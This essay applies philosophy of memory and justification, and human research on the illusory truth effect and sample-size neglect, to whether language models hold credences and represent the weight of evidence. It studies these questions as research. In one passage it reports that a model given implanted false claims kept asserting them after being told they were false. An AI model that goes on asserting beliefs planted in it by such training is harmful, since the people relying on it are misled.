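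Richard Feldman (1989), reviewing the book, objected that people often acquire a new justification after losing the old one. He no longer knew how he had learned that Mario Cuomo was the governor of New York. But he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were generally right and that nobody had recently corrected him about the governor, and he thought this could justify the belief. If he had no forecast and no such general support for believing that next Sunday would be sunny, that belief would be unjustified.

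Feldman's view suggests that a model has a current reason to trust "Canberra", even though the documents are gone, if its answers about capital cities are nearly always right and something in its hidden states indicates this. An answer about the birthplace of a minor botanist would be more like the belief about the picnic. On Harman's view, both answers are acceptable until something undermines them.

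Harman's rule seems to permit people to keep beliefs too long. In debriefing experiments, psychologists give people false information, such as invented test scores, and then reveal that they made it up. Many people still believe what the scores suggested. *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm* (2012) argues that this is irrational even on a coherence theory, because the debriefing positively undermines the belief. Similarly, Slocum and colleagues' model kept asserting implanted claims after they told it that it had just learned something false.

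Other philosophers judge a belief by how it came about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* describes process reliabilism as the most popular theory of this type. Very roughly, it holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process formed and preserved it, even if the believer can't cite any evidence. This theory is the most favorable to language models, since they answer more accurately about facts with more relevant documents in the training data. But reliability is a success rate, so it supports a higher credence and not a separate weight. If a model is right equally often about two kinds of fact, reliabilism treats its beliefs about both as equally justified, even if one kind is mentioned more often. Whether a belief is justified also depends on the kind of claim, because pretraining is a good way to learn capitals but a poor way to learn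 who first made a witty remark.

Reliabilism is a historical theory, which means that the past itself can justify a present belief, while time-slice theories hold that only the believer's present state matters. The encyclopedia describes a case in which a demon creates Vic, an exact mental duplicate of a man called Ric. Vic has all of Ric's stored beliefs but has never learned anything. A programmer who typed in a trained model's parameter values by chance would produce the equivalent of Vic, and the two models would respond identically to every prompt. Experiments on a finished model therefore can't show whether its history justifies its answers. They can only show whether the amount of evidence left a trace, which a present signal for weight would require.

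A model trained on copied mentions is in a situation similar to what philosophers call forgotten defeat, in which a person once had a reason to doubt a belief but no longer remembers it. Some hold that forgetting the reason cannot make the belief more justified, a view known as "garbage in, garbage out". Others reply that once the doubts are forgotten, the person has only reasons to believe. The model's case is slightly different if it never registered that 500 articles shared one source, because it had nothing to forget. Even so, the first view seems right about evidential weight, since a reasoner who loses track of the copying still has only one source.

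Epistemic conservatives hold that merely having a belief gives a person some reason to keep it. Critics object that someone who keeps both the belief and the original evidence would then be better justified than the evidence allows. The philosopher Matthew McGrath answers that keeping the belief may not make it more justified, only harder to defeat. His answer is close to the distinction between credence and resilience. If he is right, a belief could become more resilient without any new evidence.

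### Repetition and sample size in people

People also tend to rate repeated statements as more truthful when the repetition gives them no reason to. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed participants obscure trivia, such as the length of a giraffe's pregnancy, and asked how interesting each statement was. Some statements appeared once and others up to nine times. A week later, the 51 people in the final sample rated 100 statements from 1 (not truthful) to 6 (very truthful). Statements they had seen before averaged 4.49, and new ones averaged 3.76. A second experiment used up to 27 repetitions. In both experiments, ratings kept rising roughly with the logarithm of the number of repetitions, and the largest increase came from the second encounter.

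All the statements were true, so repetition moved people's ratings closer to the truth. According to earlier studies that Hassan and Barber cite, it would have been just as effective with unfamiliar false statements. The experimenters had only shown the same sentence again, so repetition caused the improvement without giving people a new reason to believe the statement.

Repetition modestly increases how true people judge a statement to be. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correction for signs that small studies exaggerate the effect, repetition raised judged truth by 0.37 standard deviations, though the effect varied widely between studies.

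The usual explanation is fluency, the ease with which a person processes a statement. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people have learned that statements that are easy to process tend to be true. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing* (2025) points out that relying on fluency may be sensible for people who mostly read reliable sources, though advertisers can exploit it. However, Ye and colleagues describe research in which the effect reversed after people came to associate fluency with falsehood, and *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* reports that repetition can also make information seem more fake. Fluency therefore needs some learned connection with truth before it can support a belief.

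When people have real evidence, they tend to pay too little attention to how much of it there is. Griffin and Tversky (1992), in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, distinguished the strength of evidence from its weight. Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues (2001), in *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets*, summarise strength as how extreme the information is and weight as how statistically reliable it is. People focus too much on strength, which makes them overconfident about striking results from small samples and underconfident about moderate results from large ones.

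Suppose a spun coin lands on one side three times in five, but you don't know which side. Each head raises the odds that the coin favours heads by a factor of 1.5, and each tail lowers them by the same factor. Three heads in 3 spins and ten heads in 17 spins both leave heads ahead by three, so both give a probability of 0.77 that the coin favours heads. On Griffin and Tversky's account, people will be more confident after three heads in 3 spins, because the proportion of heads is more extreme.

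The smaller models in the coin-toss experiments made a comparable mistake, responding in nearly the same way whether a summary reported 8 tosses or 64. If people have beliefs despite neglecting sample size, the same neglect does not show that a model has none. The human results also suggest that frequency effects need not reflect sensitivity to evidence, because the same person can undervalue a large sample and be swayed by a sentence just from seeing it nine times.

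### When does a model have a credence?

A model can have reasons for its beliefs only if it has beliefs. A common objection to the idea that language models have beliefs is that they only predict text. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) reply that a system's training goal does not determine how it achieves that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce.

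They recommend looking for beliefs inside the model. The classic way to find a person's credence is to offer bets, but nobody can pay a language model, and it is unclear that it would care about money. They propose four standards that an internal representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- accuracy, which means that it tends to mark true claims as true;
- coherence, so that it doesn't mark both a claim and its denial as probable;
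- uniformity, so that it works in the same way across subjects;
- use, which means that the model relies on it in deciding what to output.

None of these standards concerns the amount of evidence. A representation could meet all four and still hold only a single number for each claim, so finding beliefs in a model would not show whether it also represents the weight of the evidence for them.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who say a model is 75 per cent confident usually mean it literally. They find it plausible that models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. A probe that classifies claims as true or false from a model's hidden states, for instance, does not show that the model has a degree of confidence in each claim.

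Keeling and Street also doubt the usual ways of measuring credences. Researchers often infer a credence from how frequently a model repeats an answer, but that frequency depends on temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the output probabilities. If a model answers "yes" 75 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, it will answer "yes" 90 per cent of the time at 0.5 and 63 per cent at 2. They suggest using 1, the usual value in training, and sampling from the full range of tokens. Even then, they see no established mechanism that would make the answers reflect a credence. The problem with using output probabilities instead is that they attach to tokens, not to claims about the world.

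### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) avoid some of these doubts by asking whether a credence helps to predict what a model does. They gave nine models 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will score higher. For each case they collected three judgements of probability, one of them a number, and 13 decisions, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet.

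They assumed that one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all the answers to a case. The chance that the model takes a given action then follows

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z,

where α and β depend on the question and β is positive, so a higher z always makes the action more likely. They fitted these constants on some cases. On new cases, they estimated z from a model's probability judgements and used it to predict the decisions, and then did the reverse.

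This worked well for the most capable models. The predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, and z explained about 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. For the best models, the single stated probability had over 90 per cent of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined. Strong models also mostly treated equivalent questions alike. For example, a bet that gains two points or loses one is worth taking at any probability above a third, and these models used nearly the same threshold for the bet as when the prompt stated the threshold directly. Weaker models were often more reluctant to act when the question was about a bet.

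Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case two hidden numbers, which hardly improved the predictions. This does not rule out a separate weight, because all 16 questions concern the same yes-or-no matter on the evidence already in the prompt. Coins A and B would get identical answers to questions of this kind, and no question asked how the probability would change after more evidence. The study is strong evidence that capable models act on something like a credence, but it provides no evidence either way about weight. Because each case supplies its evidence in the prompt, the study also does not test facts learned from thousands of documents.

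### Four descriptions of the same state

Suppose a model gives each of two claims a probability of 0.6, but its training data mentioned one 5 times and the other 5,000 times. The table compares what four descriptions of the model's state predict will happen when the model reads ten contrary reports. The figures count each mention and each report as one observation.

| Description | Claim with 5 mentions | Claim with 5,000 mentions |
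|---|---|---|
| One credence | 0.6, falling as far as the other claim | 0.6, falling as far as the other claim |
| Credence and weight | 0.6, falling to 0.20 | 0.6, falling to 0.599 |
| Range of probabilities | 0.43–0.71, moving to 0.18–0.29 | 0.5998–0.6002, moving to 0.5986–0.5990 |
| Credence and familiarity cue | 0.6, same fall, more refusals | 0.6, same fall, fewer refusals |

A single credence is the simplest description, and Smolin and Wilder's results favour it. It is also all a reasoner needs if a claim is either true or false and the reliability of each independent source is known. In that case, a contrary report from a source that is right 80 per cent of the time would lower the credence in both claims from 0.6 to 0.27. But a model's current estimate did not determine how it responded to new coin tosses. Li and colleagues therefore count two states as the same belief only if they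 produce the same answers however the question is asked, both now and after the same new evidence.

Adding a weight to the credence would explain how equal estimates can respond differently to new evidence. An ideal learner also needs such a weight when it does not know how reliable its sources are. If this description is right about facts from training, new evidence should quickly change a model's credence in a rarely mentioned claim and barely change its credence in a common one. So far nobody has found a signal that behaves like this, and the weight that models gave to coin tosses changed with the wording of the question. Facts are also an imperfect match for coin tosses. If 3,000 independent sources that are right 60 per cent of the time supported a birthplace and 2,000 denied it, the claim would be almost certain. A model that still gave it a credence of 0.6 would have failed to use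 its evidence, and it would be odd to credit the model with a weight of 5,000 observations.

Joyce preferred sets of probabilities because a range suits cases in which the evidence is too thin to justify an exact figure. The ranges in the table come from considering every beta prior worth two observations, whatever its mean, and supposing that three fifths of the mentions supported each claim. *The application of Dempster-Shafer theory* defends a related approach, in which one measure expresses how likely a claim is and another how far the evidence justifies it. The two usually rise together, but they measure different things. Describing a model's belief as a range predicts that the model will commit itself less firmly on the rare claim, perhaps by refusing bets both for and against it at odds near 0.6. But a language model computes one exact probability for each token, so researchers would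 have to infer the range from how its answers vary between prompts, and weaker models' answers already vary with the framing of a question for reasons unrelated to evidence.

The remaining description adds a familiarity cue that influences behaviour but does not count as evidence. Existing research gives it some support, since researchers have found signals of this kind, and in some models changing them changes whether the model answers or refuses. The description predicts that a model will answer more readily about the claim with 5,000 mentions but give up both claims equally easily. Its weak point is the claim that the cue is not evidence. If familiar claims are usually true, a model could learn to treat familiarity as a sign of accuracy, much as Feldman relied on his good record with politicians. Fluency makes people more likely to judge a claim true, so a similar cue in a model might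 already be part of the 0.6.

An experiment could test this by adapting the reversal that Ye and colleagues describe in people. Researchers would train one copy of a model on text in which claims about familiar names are usually true and another on text in which they are usually false, then ask both about new claims. If familiarity raised the first copy's credence and lowered the second's, the models would be using it as evidence. If it made both copies answer more readily without changing their credences, it would be only a cue.
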